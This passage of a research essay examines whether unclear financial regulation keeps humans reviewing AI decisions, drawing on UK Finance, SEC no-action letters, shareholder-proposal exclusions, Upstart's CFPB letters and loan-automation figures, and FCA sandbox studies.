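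*Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) provides the most direct support for the claim about silence. UK Finance, a trade body for about 300 firms, wrote it in response to a call for views from a forum of British regulators. UK Finance reported that firms do not know "what level of human oversight should be maintained", or how and when to provide it, and so find it hard to be confident that they comply. It added that uncertainty could discourage investment and slow innovation.

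This is evidence that the doubt is real, but weaker evidence of its effects. UK Finance summarized its members' views without counting how many held each one, and it did not report that any firm kept a human reviewer because of the uncertainty. The regulators had also asked about "regulatory challenges", which invites complaints about regulation rather than about other problems, such as unreliable software.

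UK Finance did not want the regulators to resolve the doubt by publishing guidance on agents. It warned that if they issued guidance early, they might misunderstand a complex technology and have to rework it. It preferred workshops, sandboxes and informal discussions about real uses. But it did want changes to the customer authentication rules for payments, and it saw some merit in reviewing the rules on financial advice.

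That position makes sense because guidance can raise a firm's legal risk as well as lower it. A firm that expected the FCA to permit agents to act without approval would want written guidance quickly, while one that feared a requirement for human approval would rather continue discussions. UK Finance's members probably include both kinds of firm, but a group confident of getting permission would have less reason to fear premature guidance.

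Members also complained about slow supervision. Approval for one AI use took 18 months, and UK Finance guessed that the cause was staff shortages, a lack of skills or regulatory caution. During such a delay, a firm may keep its existing process, including any human reviewer. The need for approval is already clear, so faster answers would help that firm more than clearer rules.

American banks have raised a related complaint. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office that supervisors interpreted existing guidance on model risk and outside suppliers inconsistently, and that this was a barrier to adopting AI. Six months later the agencies revised the model-risk guidance and excluded generative and agentic AI from it.

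### Other reasons to keep a human

The simplest rival explanation is that firms keep humans in the loop because AI makes errors. In December 2025, FINRA warned that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for specialized tasks, exceed their authority, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how they reached a result. The most common use of generative AI among its members was summarizing documents and extracting information from them, where an employee can often check the answer before relying on it. Models have improved considerably since that warning, and Ruppert has seen brokers begin putting agents to practical use, although FINRA had not changed its rules. Better software would explain that shift, whereas growing regulatory silence would not.

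Clear accountability may also keep humans in the loop. The FCA has reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for an agent's actions, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Under Britain's senior managers regime, a named executive answers for each major area of a firm and can face a personal penalty for failing to take reasonable steps. That gives the executive good reason to want a person checking the agent's work, and clearer guidance on who is responsible would strengthen that reason.

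Accountability does not necessarily require prior review, though. An executive can answer for a system that staff test, monitor and sample, just as executives already answer for thousands of decisions they never see. But it is still unclear how much checking counts as reasonable, which is partly why British firms told the UK government that they wanted practical detail on accountability. The rival explanations therefore partly overlap in Britain, because the law makes clear who will take the blame but not what that person must do to avoid it.

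Private lawsuits add a risk that financial regulators can't easily remove. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker, found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage. The percentage exaggerates the trend because few people used generative AI in 2021. But a bank that can't insure against an agent's mistakes may keep a human reviewer even if every regulator approves of the agent.

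Some customers want a person involved. The Mills Review found that one in five UK adults are open to letting AI make decisions for them, and that demand is strongest for help with debt, pensions and investments. Many of the other adults would presumably hesitate. Their reluctance could explain why a bank keeps human advisers, but not why its staff approve decisions that customers don't see being made.

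Old software is another plausible reason humans stay in the loop, though the evidence is thin. If an agent can't enter its decision in a bank's decades-old account system, an employee has to type it in, and a safe harbor won't change that. The five themes in the UK government's plan don't include old systems, but the plan was meant to identify problems that government, regulators and industry could tackle together, so the omission doesn't show that old systems are unimportant.

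Financial advice offers the best evidence that law keeps humans involved. About 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, according to the Mills Review, and people regularly ask them about budgeting, saving and investing. Those chatbots answer without a human adviser. The UK government noted that customers can't get equivalent features from their own banks. Errors and customer trust do not easily explain that difference, because banks can use similar models and serve many of the same customers.

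However, the cause is mostly regulation rather than regulatory silence. A bank that gives personal advice must meet standards of suitability and accountability, while a chatbot company outside the regulated sector does not face the same duties. These standards come close to a restrictive default for the bank, so if new rules on advice increased automation, that would support only the claim about permission. A bank also has more to lose than a chatbot company if its advice goes wrong, because customers can hold it liable.

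Payments follow the same pattern. UK Finance explained that existing authentication rules limit how many purchases an agent can make for a customer, because the customer has to prove their identity. These rules are clear, and the human they keep in the loop is the customer rather than a bank employee.

### What would tell the causes apart

Each explanation predicts something different about when firms drop prior review and where they keep it longest.

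| Possible cause | What should lead a firm to drop prior review | Where prior review should last longest |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear guidance | A regulator confirms that the firm doesn't need it | Uses that no regulator has addressed, even if errors are rare |
| Errors | The software improves | Uses where mistakes are common or expensive |
| Personal accountability | Regulators accept testing and sampling as reasonable steps | Uses for which a named executive could face a penalty |
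| Customer trust | Customers become used to AI decisions | Decisions that customers see being made |
| Old systems | The firm replaces its core software | Firms with the oldest software |

Researchers could test this by comparing national banks, whose examiners now use the OCC's November framework, with similar state-chartered banks. Suppose that before November people approved 80% of agents' actions at both groups, and that a year later they approved 50% at the national banks and 60% at the others. Better software could explain the shared 20-point fall. The extra 10-point fall at the national banks would estimate the framework's effect, provided that nothing else had affected the two groups differently. State examiners received their own guide in September, so the comparison would measure the effect of one guide against another and might miss most of the effect of ending regulatory silence.

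Banks that operate in both Britain and the US could provide a sharper comparison. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applies its model-risk policy to all models that inform business decisions, and UK Finance complained that generative AI had greatly increased the number of models that banks must check. American guidance now excludes generative AI models. If the claim about silence is right, a bank that runs the same agent in both countries with similar error rates should do more prior review in the US. More prior review in Britain would suggest that existing rules matter more. Researchers would need to allow for other legal differences, including British data protection law, which gives people some safeguards against fully automated decisions.

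The new survey by the Bank of England and the FCA was already under way before the FCA's autumn publications, so it could provide a baseline for a before-and-after comparison, especially if it asked how many decisions each system makes, how many a person approves first and how often that person changes the result. If it finds that far more than 2% of AI uses are fully autonomous, autonomy was already growing while the guidance was still scattered.

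An experiment could test the cause more directly. Researchers could describe the same loan agent to several hundred compliance officers and ask each whether to keep prior review. They would randomly vary whether the regulator has said nothing, allowed the agent to act alone or required human approval, and whether the agent makes an error in 1% or 0.02% of cases. If officers who read about silence kept prior review much more often than those who read about permission, even at the lower error rate, unclear guidance would be one reason they keep it, not just something they complain about. Officers might choose differently with their own bank's money at stake, so researchers would still need to check the result against what banks do.

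## What do SEC no-action letters change, and what happens without them?

The SEC's staff have answered firms' legal questions by letter for decades, so there is a long record of what firms do once they have a regulator's informal permission. Two groups of firms have also had to manage without answers. Automated investment advisers had no SEC staff guidance written for them until 2017. In November 2025, the staff stopped giving their usual rulings to companies that wanted to keep shareholders' proposals off the ballot.

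### From one firm's question to an industry's practice

A firm's lawyer describes a planned transaction to the SEC's staff and argues that the law permits it. If the staff agree, they usually review the facts and the law in their reply before granting the request, as the SEC explains to investors. In 1970, the SEC adopted a policy of making these exchanges public. Other lawyers read them and arrange their clients' transactions to match, even though neither the commission nor a court has to follow the staff's view.

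In 1968 one SEC division was writing about 5,000 letters a year, roughly 80% of the agency's total, according to Lockhart's *SEC No-Action Letters*. Most addressed whether an investor who had acquired unregistered shares could resell them without registering the sale. The law required registration if the investor had bought the shares "with a view to" distributing them to the public, so the answer depended on the investor's intent at the time of purchase. When someone wanted to sell after only six months, the staff usually inferred an intent to distribute and refused, though an unforeseen financial setback could change their minds.

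The staff refused 40% of a sample of 351 requests, and many of the refused sales would probably have gone unnoticed if nobody had asked. Lockhart traced much of the demand for letters to brokers, who faced discipline for handling an illegal sale. The SEC had told them not to rely only on the opinion of the seller's lawyer, and it brought proceedings against 489 individuals in the fiscal years 1966 to 1969. Investigators also asked fewer questions about a sale when they found a no-action letter in the file, so brokers learned to insist on one in any doubtful case.

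People say something similar about AI and human reviewers. The law was unclear, individuals faced the penalties, and brokers delayed sales to get protection that a clearer rule would have made unnecessary. In 1972 the SEC adopted such a rule, Rule 144, which lets investors resell shares if they meet published conditions, such as a minimum holding period. The staff said they would stop writing no-action letters about shares bought after the rule took effect. Lockhart expected some questions to continue because the rule left terms such as "control" undefined.

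### Why lawyers and courts rely on letters

Lawyers often have no better guidance than no-action letters. Bradford (1999) argued that where courts and formal rules leave a question open, the SEC staff's position becomes the law in practice, even if it departs from the statute. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, has made a similar complaint, which the legal news service Law360 reported under the headline *SEC's Peirce Says 'No-Action' Relief Has Become Secret Law*.

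Judges have added to the letters' influence. Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, found that courts had described the letters as everything from law to decisions not to prosecute. Many courts deferred to them automatically, as if the full commission had issued them, but Nagy thought judges should examine the staff's reasoning first. According to *The Underground Rulification of the Ordinary*, an appeals court in a later dispute between Walmart and a church that owned shares in the company drew a rule-like test from a series of letters, while the staff preferred a more flexible standard.

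This deference may be fading. The Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges must interpret statutes for themselves. National Law Review's *Second Circuit Applies Loper Bright to Reject Reliance on SEC Definition* (2026) reports that an appeals court applied that decision to the SEC in February 2026 and threw out a finding of liability. That case concerned the commission's own reading of the law, so courts will probably defer even less to a letter from its staff when a customer sues.

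### How two letters helped advisers hand over their votes

Two letters from 2004 dealt with something like removing a human decision-maker, though no AI was involved. Investment advisers vote their clients' shares at company meetings, and an adviser can have a conflict of interest, for example if it also manages the company's pension plan. Egan-Jones and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) sell voting recommendations to advisers. In the Egan-Jones letter, the staff accepted that an adviser could show its votes were free of such conflicts by following an independent firm's recommendations under a policy set in advance, provided it first checked that the firm was competent and impartial. In the ISS letter, the staff allowed advisers to make that check by reviewing the firm's procedures for handling conflicts, instead of investigating its ties to each company.

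These conditions moved the adviser's work from individual votes to occasional checks on a supplier. Many advisers adopted the arrangement, and some automated nearly all of the process by letting the supplier's platform fill in and submit their votes, which critics called robo-voting.

The staff withdrew both letters in September 2018, which Carlton Fields' *Use of Non-Binding SEC Staff Guidance Called Into Question* described as a possible sign that the SEC was moving away from non-binding staff guidance. Automatic voting continued after the withdrawal, and in 2020 the SEC issued guidance on it. The letters were probably not the only cause of the practice, because advisers with shares in thousands of companies had a strong financial reason to outsource their votes with or without a letter.

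A letter's conditions can also become law and outlast the letter. In a 2014 letter, the staff let brokers arrange sales of private companies without registering. FindKnowDo's *SEC Issues No-Action Relief Regarding M&A Broker Registration* lists some of the conditions, including that the buyers take at least 25% of the company and actively run it. Congress later enacted a similar exemption, with a 25% test for control, and the staff withdrew the letter.

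An older letter had allowed an unregistered "finder" to help sell securities directly. The SEC staff gradually backed away from it and withdrew it in March 2000. According to New England Biz Law Update (2014), few finders registered during that time and few were caught, although more and more lawyers warned companies against using them. Legal uncertainty seems to have worried companies with careful lawyers more than it worried the finders.

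### Automated advisers before and after 2017

An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, asks a client to fill in an online questionnaire, uses software to choose a portfolio, and then manages the account. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes the firm a fiduciary, which must act in its clients' interests, but doesn't require a person to approve each portfolio, so the firm may leave that choice to software by default.

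SEC (2017) announced the first staff guidance written for automated advisers, 15 years after the agency began to address them. A 2002 rule let advisers that worked almost entirely through an interactive website register with the SEC instead of with individual states. Employees of firms that used the rule could not add their own advice to the software's, except for a handful of clients. One of the SEC's earliest rules on automated advice therefore gave small firms a reason not to have employees advise clients.

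The staff's 2017 guidance, reprinted in full in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), describes some robo-advisers whose clients had little or no contact with a person, and others whose employees discussed and refined each plan with the client. The staff did not count how many firms did each, but the range suggests that the lack of specific guidance had not forced firms to keep a human involved. Some may have offered human advisers simply because clients wanted them.

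The guidance suggested that firms tell clients how much human involvement there was, but did not require more of it. It gave the example of a firm whose staff "oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account". If a client gave contradictory answers, the firm could have an employee follow up or have the website point out the contradiction. The guidance also recommended testing the software before and after launch. A cautious firm could reasonably conclude that the SEC would accept software that nobody checked account by account, provided the firm disclosed this and supervised the software.

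State regulators could be stricter. In a 2016 policy statement that Morgan Lewis reprinted, the Massachusetts securities regulator doubted that fully automated advisers could meet the duties of a state-registered adviser. This was clear guidance in favor of keeping people involved, but it did not apply to the large firms registered with the SEC.

The SEC brought its first enforcement actions aimed at robo-advisers in 2018 (Stradley Ronon, 2021). In 2021 its examiners reported that nearly all the robo-advisers they had examined received deficiency letters, most often about compliance programs and portfolio management (Seward & Kissel, 2021). So these firms had automated despite legal risk. But the task they automated left fairly little room for serious mistakes, since a typical robo-adviser of the time chose among a few diversified portfolios. An AI agent that trades freely or arranges loans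 can make costlier mistakes, so a firm might be less willing to take the legal risk of using one.

### The withdrawn rule on predictive data analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules for brokers and advisers that use predictive analytics, AI or similar technology with investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the SEC wanted to stop firms from using the technology to steer investors in ways that benefited the firm at investors' expense. Firms would have had to eliminate such conflicts of interest or neutralize their effects. The rules would also have covered employees who passed on the software's recommendations, so firms could not have avoided them by keeping a human involved.

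An insurance trade group objected to the proposal's "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens", according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. It said in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) that it did not intend to issue final rules and would start any future action with a new proposal.

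For almost two years, a firm planning to automate its advice had a reason to wait until it knew what the final rules would cost. The withdrawal removed that reason but did not permit anything new, and advisers still owe clients the same duties.

### A season without the staff's rulings

Shareholders of US companies can submit proposals, on anything from board elections to climate reports, for a vote at the annual meeting. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires the company to put a proposal on the ballot unless one of the rule's grounds for exclusion applies. Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked SEC staff for a no-action letter. Investors generally accepted the result even if they would have liked to vote, according to *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (Gerber and Gim, 2026).

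On November 17, 2025, SEC staff said they would stop giving their views on almost all requests to exclude shareholder proposals. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025) reports that they cited limited resources after a long government shutdown. A company could still get a letter of no objection by stating without qualification that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, but the staff would not assess its argument. About 95% of companies' notices included that statement.

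Some investors expected companies to exclude proposals en masse. Morrison (2026), in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*, gives counts from the data firm Proxy Analytics for seasons that run from July to June:

| | 2025 season | 2026 season | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals submitted | 864 | 726 | −16% |
| Requests or notices to exclude | 355 | 227 | −36% |
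| Proposals excluded | 192 | 174 | −9% |
| Share of proposals excluded | 22% | 24% | +2 points |

Companies tried to exclude far fewer proposals, but a larger share of their attempts succeeded. If each request covered one proposal, the number of requests that failed or lapsed dropped from 163 in 2025 to 53 in 2026. That accounts for 110 of the 128 fewer requests. Companies could previously ask the staff about a weak case and print the proposal if the staff said no. Under the new system, a company that filed a notice was announcing a decision it might have to defend in court, so it had little reason to file one for a weak case.

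*Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026) found that exclusion notices fell by 48.5% while proposals that went to a vote fell by only about 12.4%, and concluded that companies were reluctant to exclude proposals without the SEC's backing. Its 2026 count leaves out notices filed before November 17, which exaggerates the drop in notices. Gerber and Gim likewise report that companies often printed proposals that they had reasonable arguments for excluding.

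Those companies behaved as the claim about silence predicts, but the share of proposals excluded did not fall. In 2025, companies filed 44 notices to exclude proposals from one investor, Chris Mueller, who repeatedly failed to show that he was eligible and submitted nothing in 2026. If all 44 succeeded, companies excluded about 18% of everyone else's proposals in 2025, so the rise to 24% was steeper than the overall figures suggest. Some companies probably became more cautious while others excluded proposals that the staff would have made them print, but we can't tell from the totals how many did each.

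Companies also knew roughly what the SEC's leadership thought, so they had less to fear from the agency's silence. In October 2025 its chair, Paul Atkins, had called for a fundamental reassessment of the rule and invited companies to try a new argument for excluding nonbinding proposals.

The change had more effect on whose proposals were excluded. Holt and colleagues found that the percentage of notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and similar investors fell by more than half. About 45% of the excluded proposals came from one individual, John Chevedden. Institutions can afford to sue, and a few did. Of six lawsuits against companies, three settled quickly, with the companies conceding much of what the investors wanted. In another, New York State's pension fund won an order that put its proposal on the ballot. The plaintiffs in the other two failed to get such an order.

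In the cost model, a staff letter brought the legal risk of excluding a proposal close to zero, whoever submitted it. Without the staff's judgment, the risk depended on whether that person could sue. Firms that use AI might respond to regulatory silence in the same way. A bank unsure of the rules might keep human review for large corporate borrowers, who have lawyers, and drop it for people with small loans, who are much less likely to sue over a mistake.

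SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), published on August 14, ended staff responses to companies' notices, even letters of no objection, though companies must still file the notices. SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), proposed on September 16, would abolish the rule and leave the matter to state law and companies' own governing documents. The 2027 season could have been a cleaner test of how companies act when the staff are silent, but companies may now act partly on what they expect the law to become.

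### Could a letter on an AI agent spread the same way?

Most no-action letters concern matters other than AI autonomy. The index in the SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* has headings such as broker registration, record-keeping and capital requirements. These letters can change who needs a license or how much paperwork a firm does without changing who makes a decision.

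A letter that allowed an AI agent to act alone would also be harder for other firms to use as a guide than one about reselling shares. A broker in 1970 could compare two sales by who was selling, how long they had held the shares and why they were selling. For an AI agent, the relevant facts would include its error rate, its permissions and the model it runs on. A competitor could not easily tell from a published letter whether its own agent was similar enough, and a firm that changed models might need to ask whether its letter still applied.

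Firms would probably copy the conditions too. Suppose the staff let an adviser's AI agent move clients' money between funds if a person approved any transfer above $10,000. Other advisers would adopt the same limit, including some whose agents were reliable enough for a higher one, because matching the letter would be safest. Advisers across the industry might then quickly stop reviewing small transfers in advance but keep reviewing large ones until someone asked for a new letter, however much the software had improved.

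## Did a no-action letter speed up automated lending at Upstart?

Upstart runs an AI platform through which American banks make personal loans. From September 2017 to June 2022 it held no-action letters from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer lending law. Upstart publishes the percentage of its loans that are processed without human involvement, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The automated share rose quickly under the letters, but it had almost certainly started rising before the first one, and it was higher two years after the second one ended. The letters also concerned a different part of the lending process from the one Upstart's employees handled.

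### What the software decided and what people did

An applicant answers an online questionnaire about income, education and work. For each combination of loan size and length, Upstart's model estimates how likely the applicant is to default or to repay early. It uses those estimates to approve or refuse the loan and to set the interest rate, within limits the bank has chosen. Upstart had used an underwriting model on its platform since 2014, three years before it received the no-action letter.

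After the applicant accepts an offer, Upstart verifies their identity, income and bank account. Software does this for most borrowers. When it can't confirm something, a credit analyst or fraud specialist takes over, and the borrower may have to upload a payslip or take a phone call. Upstart said in its December 2020 prospectus that about 31% of loans still involved a person. The vast majority of those loans were not fraudulent, so staff spent much of their time helping honest borrowers through the process.

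By then, the remaining human work was mostly checking facts about borrowers rather than reviewing the model's credit assessments. A rise in the share of Upstart's loans that were automated therefore mainly reflects better verification software.

### What the letters covered

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. A lender can break the law without intending to, if a neutral-looking factor puts one group at a disadvantage and the lender can't justify using it. Education could easily be such a factor, because the colleges people attend can correlate with race.

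In a 2020 application to the CFPB, Upstart said regulators expected lenders to test their models statistically for discriminatory effects but had "declined to establish firm parameters" for what results would suggest a violation by an AI model. This was a fairly pure case of regulatory silence, because the law clearly applied but nobody had said how much testing was enough.

In the first letter, dated September 14, 2017, CFPB staff wrote that they did not presently intend to recommend action against Upstart under that act over its automated underwriting of unsecured, non-revolving loans (CFPB 2017). The letter was to last three years, but staff could revoke it at any time for any reason. They stated that it was not a safe harbor, a waiver or an interpretation of the law. Like a CFTC letter, it covered only the applicant, even though banks made the loans.

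In return, Upstart sent the CFPB quarterly lending and compliance data that compared its model with a traditional one. By Upstart's figures, its model approved 27% more applicants in 2018 and 44% more in 2019, at lower average interest rates.

The CFPB extended the first letter by a few months and replaced it on November 30, 2020. The second letter was due to run until November 30, 2023, and covered the underwriting and pricing of unsecured fixed-term loans. Upstart had to do more fair-lending testing and reporting, under a plan it developed with the CFPB. It also had to notify the agency before making significant changes to the model.

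Neither the first letter nor Upstart's application for the second dealt with whether a person had to approve a loan. No general US rule requires human approval, so Upstart was allowed by default to automate it throughout.

### The automated share, year by year

The prospectus gives figures up to September 2020. Upstart (2025) reports the same measure for the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, and Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026) adds the first half of 2026. The last column is the number of loans multiplied by the share that was not automated.

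| Period | Letter in force? | Loans | Automated share | Loans involving Upstart staff (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | No | – | 0% | All |
| 2017 | From September 14 | 70,457 | 34% | 47,000 |
| 2018 | Yes | 114,125 | 53% | 54,000 |
| 2019 | Yes | 215,122 | 66% | 73,000 |
| January–September 2020 | Yes | 176,983 | 69% | 55,000 |
| January–September 2024 | No | 451,429 | 91% | 41,000 |
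| January–September 2025 | No | 1,041,361 | 91% | 94,000 |
| January–June 2026 | No | 983,370 | 91% | 89,000 |

Automation reduced the human workload only briefly. Between 2017 and 2019 the automated share of loans nearly doubled, but lending tripled, so staff handled more loans in 2019 than in 2017. Upstart's spending on customer operations, which includes verification, support and loan servicing, rose from $10.2 million to $24.9 million over those two years, partly because it hired more people. This table would reassure a regulator hoping to protect jobs but worry one hoping to keep a person checking each loan.

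### Was the rise due to the letters?

Upstart almost certainly began fully automating loans before it received its first no-action letter, so the timing doesn't fit well with the letters having caused the increase. The fully automated share did rise from 0% in late 2016 to 66% in 2019, and the first letter came in between. But the letter arrived with three and a half months of 2017 left, and 34% of that year's loans were fully automated. If Upstart had automated nothing before the letter and then immediately reached its 2018 average of 53%, nearly two-thirds of the year's loans would have had to come in those last three and a half months to produce that 34%. Upstart might still have been building in the expectation of a letter, because the CFPB had published its no-action policy in February 2016.

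The pace afterwards doesn't point to the letters either. The share of loans involving a person can't fall below zero, so it makes sense to measure the pace by the fraction of the remaining human involvement that disappeared each year. That was 29% in 2018 and 28% in 2019, both with a letter in force. Between the first nine months of 2019 and the same months of 2020, also under a letter, it was only 14%. Over the next four years it averaged 27% a year, although Upstart had no letter for about half of that time. The average could hide a difference in pace before and after June 2022, but if the letters had been driving automation, it would be surprising for the pace to hold up so well without them.

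Upstart also didn't bring back its human reviewers after the letter's protection ended. Two years later, only 9% of loans involved a person, compared with 31% in 2020. If Upstart had dropped reviewers because of that protection, it would have had a reason to restore some when it ended. This is only limited evidence that the letter didn't speed up automation, because a company that has already paid for verification software has little reason to stop using it. The letter could have prompted the original investment even if Upstart didn't need it afterward.

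The most serious problem for the claim is that the letter removed fair-lending risk, which Upstart's analysts did almost nothing to reduce. In the cost model, legal risk is a reason to keep a reviewer only if the reviewer reduces it. An analyst who checks a payslip can't tell whether the model charges one racial group too much, since that shows up only in statistics covering thousands of loans. The letter therefore gave Upstart almost no new reason to remove the analyst.

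An indirect effect is more plausible. Upstart said that more lending produces more repayment data, which improves its predictions of default and fraud, and that better fraud predictions let more borrowers skip the manual checks. If the letter reassured banks and investors, it may have increased lending and, eventually, automation. The letter may also have made Upstart more willing to use education and employment data. Nobody has measured either effect. Upstart attributed the gains in automation largely to better models and to their use in verification and fraud detection. In 2020, when it already had a letter, it expected the automated share of loans to level off, but the share then rose by more than 20 points.

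### What the percentage leaves out

A loan can count as fully automated even if a bank employee or a car dealer had to act, because Upstart counts only its own staff's involvement. The definition has loosened over time. In 2020 it required "no human involvement" from the first rate request to the payment of the money. By 2025 it ruled out only human involvement "required by the Company", and for car loans it covered only the steps up to the borrower's signature. In 2026 it covered only the steps up to approval for car loans and home-equity credit lines, because some local rules and outside parties require a person to act before funding. That work doesn't lower Upstart's published share of automated loans.

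The mix of loans also changed. Nearly all of the lending in the 2020 figures was unsecured personal loans. Upstart has since added car loans, home-equity lines and small-dollar loans, and it warns that the mix can change the percentage. For example, if it automated 95% of personal loans and 60% of home-equity lines, and home-equity lines grew from 5% to 10% of the total, the overall share would fall from about 93% to 91.5% with no change in how it handled either product. A shift like this could easily explain the dip from 92% in the first half of 2025 to 91% a year later.

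Finally, the percentage covers completed loans, not applications. Suppose 100 people accept an offer and the software sends 50 of them for manual checks. If half of those 50 give up when asked for documents, Upstart makes 75 loans and reports that 67% were fully automated, even though the software handled only half of the applicants by itself. An easier document process would keep more of those borrowers and so lower the reported share.

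### Lenders without a letter

A before-and-after comparison at one company can't separate the letter's effect from that of other changes, such as cheaper computing and better data. As with the guides for bank examiners, researchers would need a similar group that the letter didn't cover.

In late 2020 Upstart knew of no other lending platform with a similar fair-lending letter, so there should be plenty of lenders to compare it with, but it is hard to find one that measures automation in the same way. Rivals may also have been reassured by Upstart's letter, which the CFPB published along with the request, much as securities lawyers learn from letters to other lawyers' clients. The comparison would then make the letter's effect look smaller than it was.

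Upstart's own products allow a partial comparison. The letters covered only unsecured loans, but the company launched car lending in 2020 using the same kind of AI, so the lack of a letter evidently didn't stop it from entering that market. The share of loans automated, reported separately for car and personal loans, would show whether Upstart kept more people involved where it had no protection, although a difference could also come from the checks that car loans need on the vehicle and its title.

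### Why Upstart gave up its protection

On April 13, 2022, Upstart told the CFPB that it planned to add a significant number of new variables to its model. The CFPB wanted time to evaluate the effects. Rather than wait, Upstart asked the agency to end the no-action letter, and the CFPB ended it in June, about 17 months before it was due to expire. Upstart could then change its model without the agency's review.

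Delay hurt Upstart because it updated its model so often. It had released nine major versions in six years, and estimated that the model's accuracy advantage over a traditional benchmark grew by an average of 1.34% a month. At that rate, holding back improvements for three months would forgo about 4% growth in that advantage. In the cost model, this delay is part of r, the cost of complying with a permission. Upstart's choice suggests that r had grown larger than the legal risk the letter removed.

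So far that bet seems to have succeeded. In mid-2026 the only lawsuits Upstart described as potentially material came from shareholders, not from borrowers or regulators alleging discrimination. That doesn't show the risk was small in 2022, and a lender with a less thoroughly tested model might have fared worse.

The CFPB withdrew its no-action policy in September 2022 and did not issue a new one until January 2025. Even if Upstart had put up with the reviews, it would have had no programme under which to renew its letter when it expired in November 2023.

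## What did fintech sandboxes speed up?

The CFPB's letters to Upstart described only what the agency did not intend to do. In a sandbox, officials also help a firm design a test and then monitor it. Britain's FCA opened the first sandbox in 2016, and it probably brought some products to market sooner. It may also have helped firms raise money, but two studies reached different conclusions about that, and neither measured human oversight. The most direct evidence on oversight comes from tests of automated financial advice, in most of which a qualified adviser checked the software's output.

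### From application to exit

British law forbids firms from doing regulated financial business without authorization, so start-ups face a restrictive default. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes how the sandbox eased this restriction. Firms applied to join one of two six-month test cohorts a year. Each had to show that it did financial business in the UK or supported a firm that did, that its idea was genuinely new and would benefit consumers, that it needed the sandbox, and that it was ready to start testing. The FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants, and 41 of those accepted went on to test.

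The FCA gave each firm a case officer. It could also grant restricted authorization, a license limited to the activities and volumes in the test plan. It could waive a rule, give the firm individual guidance on how the rules applied to it, or write a letter promising no enforcement action.

Restricted authorization was the tool the FCA used most, and it gave firms less freedom than the word "sandbox" suggests. Although Ellis wrote in *Nationwide to develop automated advice in FCA sandbox* that firms could test "without fear the FCA will pursue or punish them", a firm with restricted authorization still had to meet the licensing conditions for whatever it was testing. Many start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance could not meet the requirements for insurers, even for a small test, and had to partner with an established insurer.

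Each firm also needed an exit plan, so it could stop at any point with little harm to customers. One firm used its plan when too few people signed up. After its test, each firm sent the FCA a final report. Most firms with restricted authorization then obtained a full license.

About 75% of the first cohort finished testing, and around 90% of those were preparing a wider launch. The FCA concluded that the sandbox had cut the time and cost of reaching the market. It relied on what participants said and did not compare their launch dates with those of similar firms outside the sandbox. Participants had an obvious reason to give favorable answers, but the claim is plausible, since a start-up with a case officer spends less on consultants to explain the rules.

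Some delays were outside the FCA's control. Banks refused accounts to several participants, especially payment companies and those using digital currencies, and some of these companies could not test as planned.

### Did participants raise more money?

The larger claim about funding comes from *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche (Review of Finance, 2024). Firms joined the sandbox in different cohorts, so the researchers could compare those already in it with those that had not yet joined. A boom across all fintech companies would raise funding in both groups, so it could not produce a gap between them.

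Besides the 15% rise in capital raised, they found a 50% relative rise in the probability of raising any, so a firm with a 10% chance would move to 15%. The gains in survival and patenting suggest that entering the sandbox did more than bring forward a firm's next funding round.

The paper offers evidence for two explanations. One is that the FCA's scrutiny reduces asymmetric information, the gap between what founders know about their start-up and the little that investors know. The other is that regulatory costs fall. Only the second has much to do with regulatory silence. Investors would value the FCA's vetting even if every rule were clear, so we can't credit the whole funding gain to clearer rules.

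Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, got a different result. They studied the first five cohorts and asked two separate questions: whether sandbox firms were stronger than similar outsiders, and whether they became stronger after joining. They paired each sandbox start-up with a randomly chosen high-growth company from the same industry and founding year. That left 38 pairs with usable fundraising data and 46 with usable accounts. The averages were:

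| | Matched outsiders | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Capital raised per quarter | £722,000 | £402,000 | £325,000 |
| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |

The outsiders' high average in the second row comes from a few very large funding rounds, and the difference is not statistically significant. After allowing for industry and date, sandbox firms were 4.6 percentage points more likely than outsiders to raise capital in a given quarter. The estimated effect of joining the sandbox on that chance was −1.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Hellmann and colleagues concluded that the sandbox did more to select good firms than to improve them.

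With only 38 pairs, their estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. But a 50% increase from 19.6% would be a rise of nearly 10 points, outside that range, so the small sample doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues point to a difference in method. Cornelli and his co-authors let the effect of entry vary with a company's characteristics, while the Hellmann model only controls for them. The samples may differ too, since Hellmann and colleagues left out firms more than seven years old.

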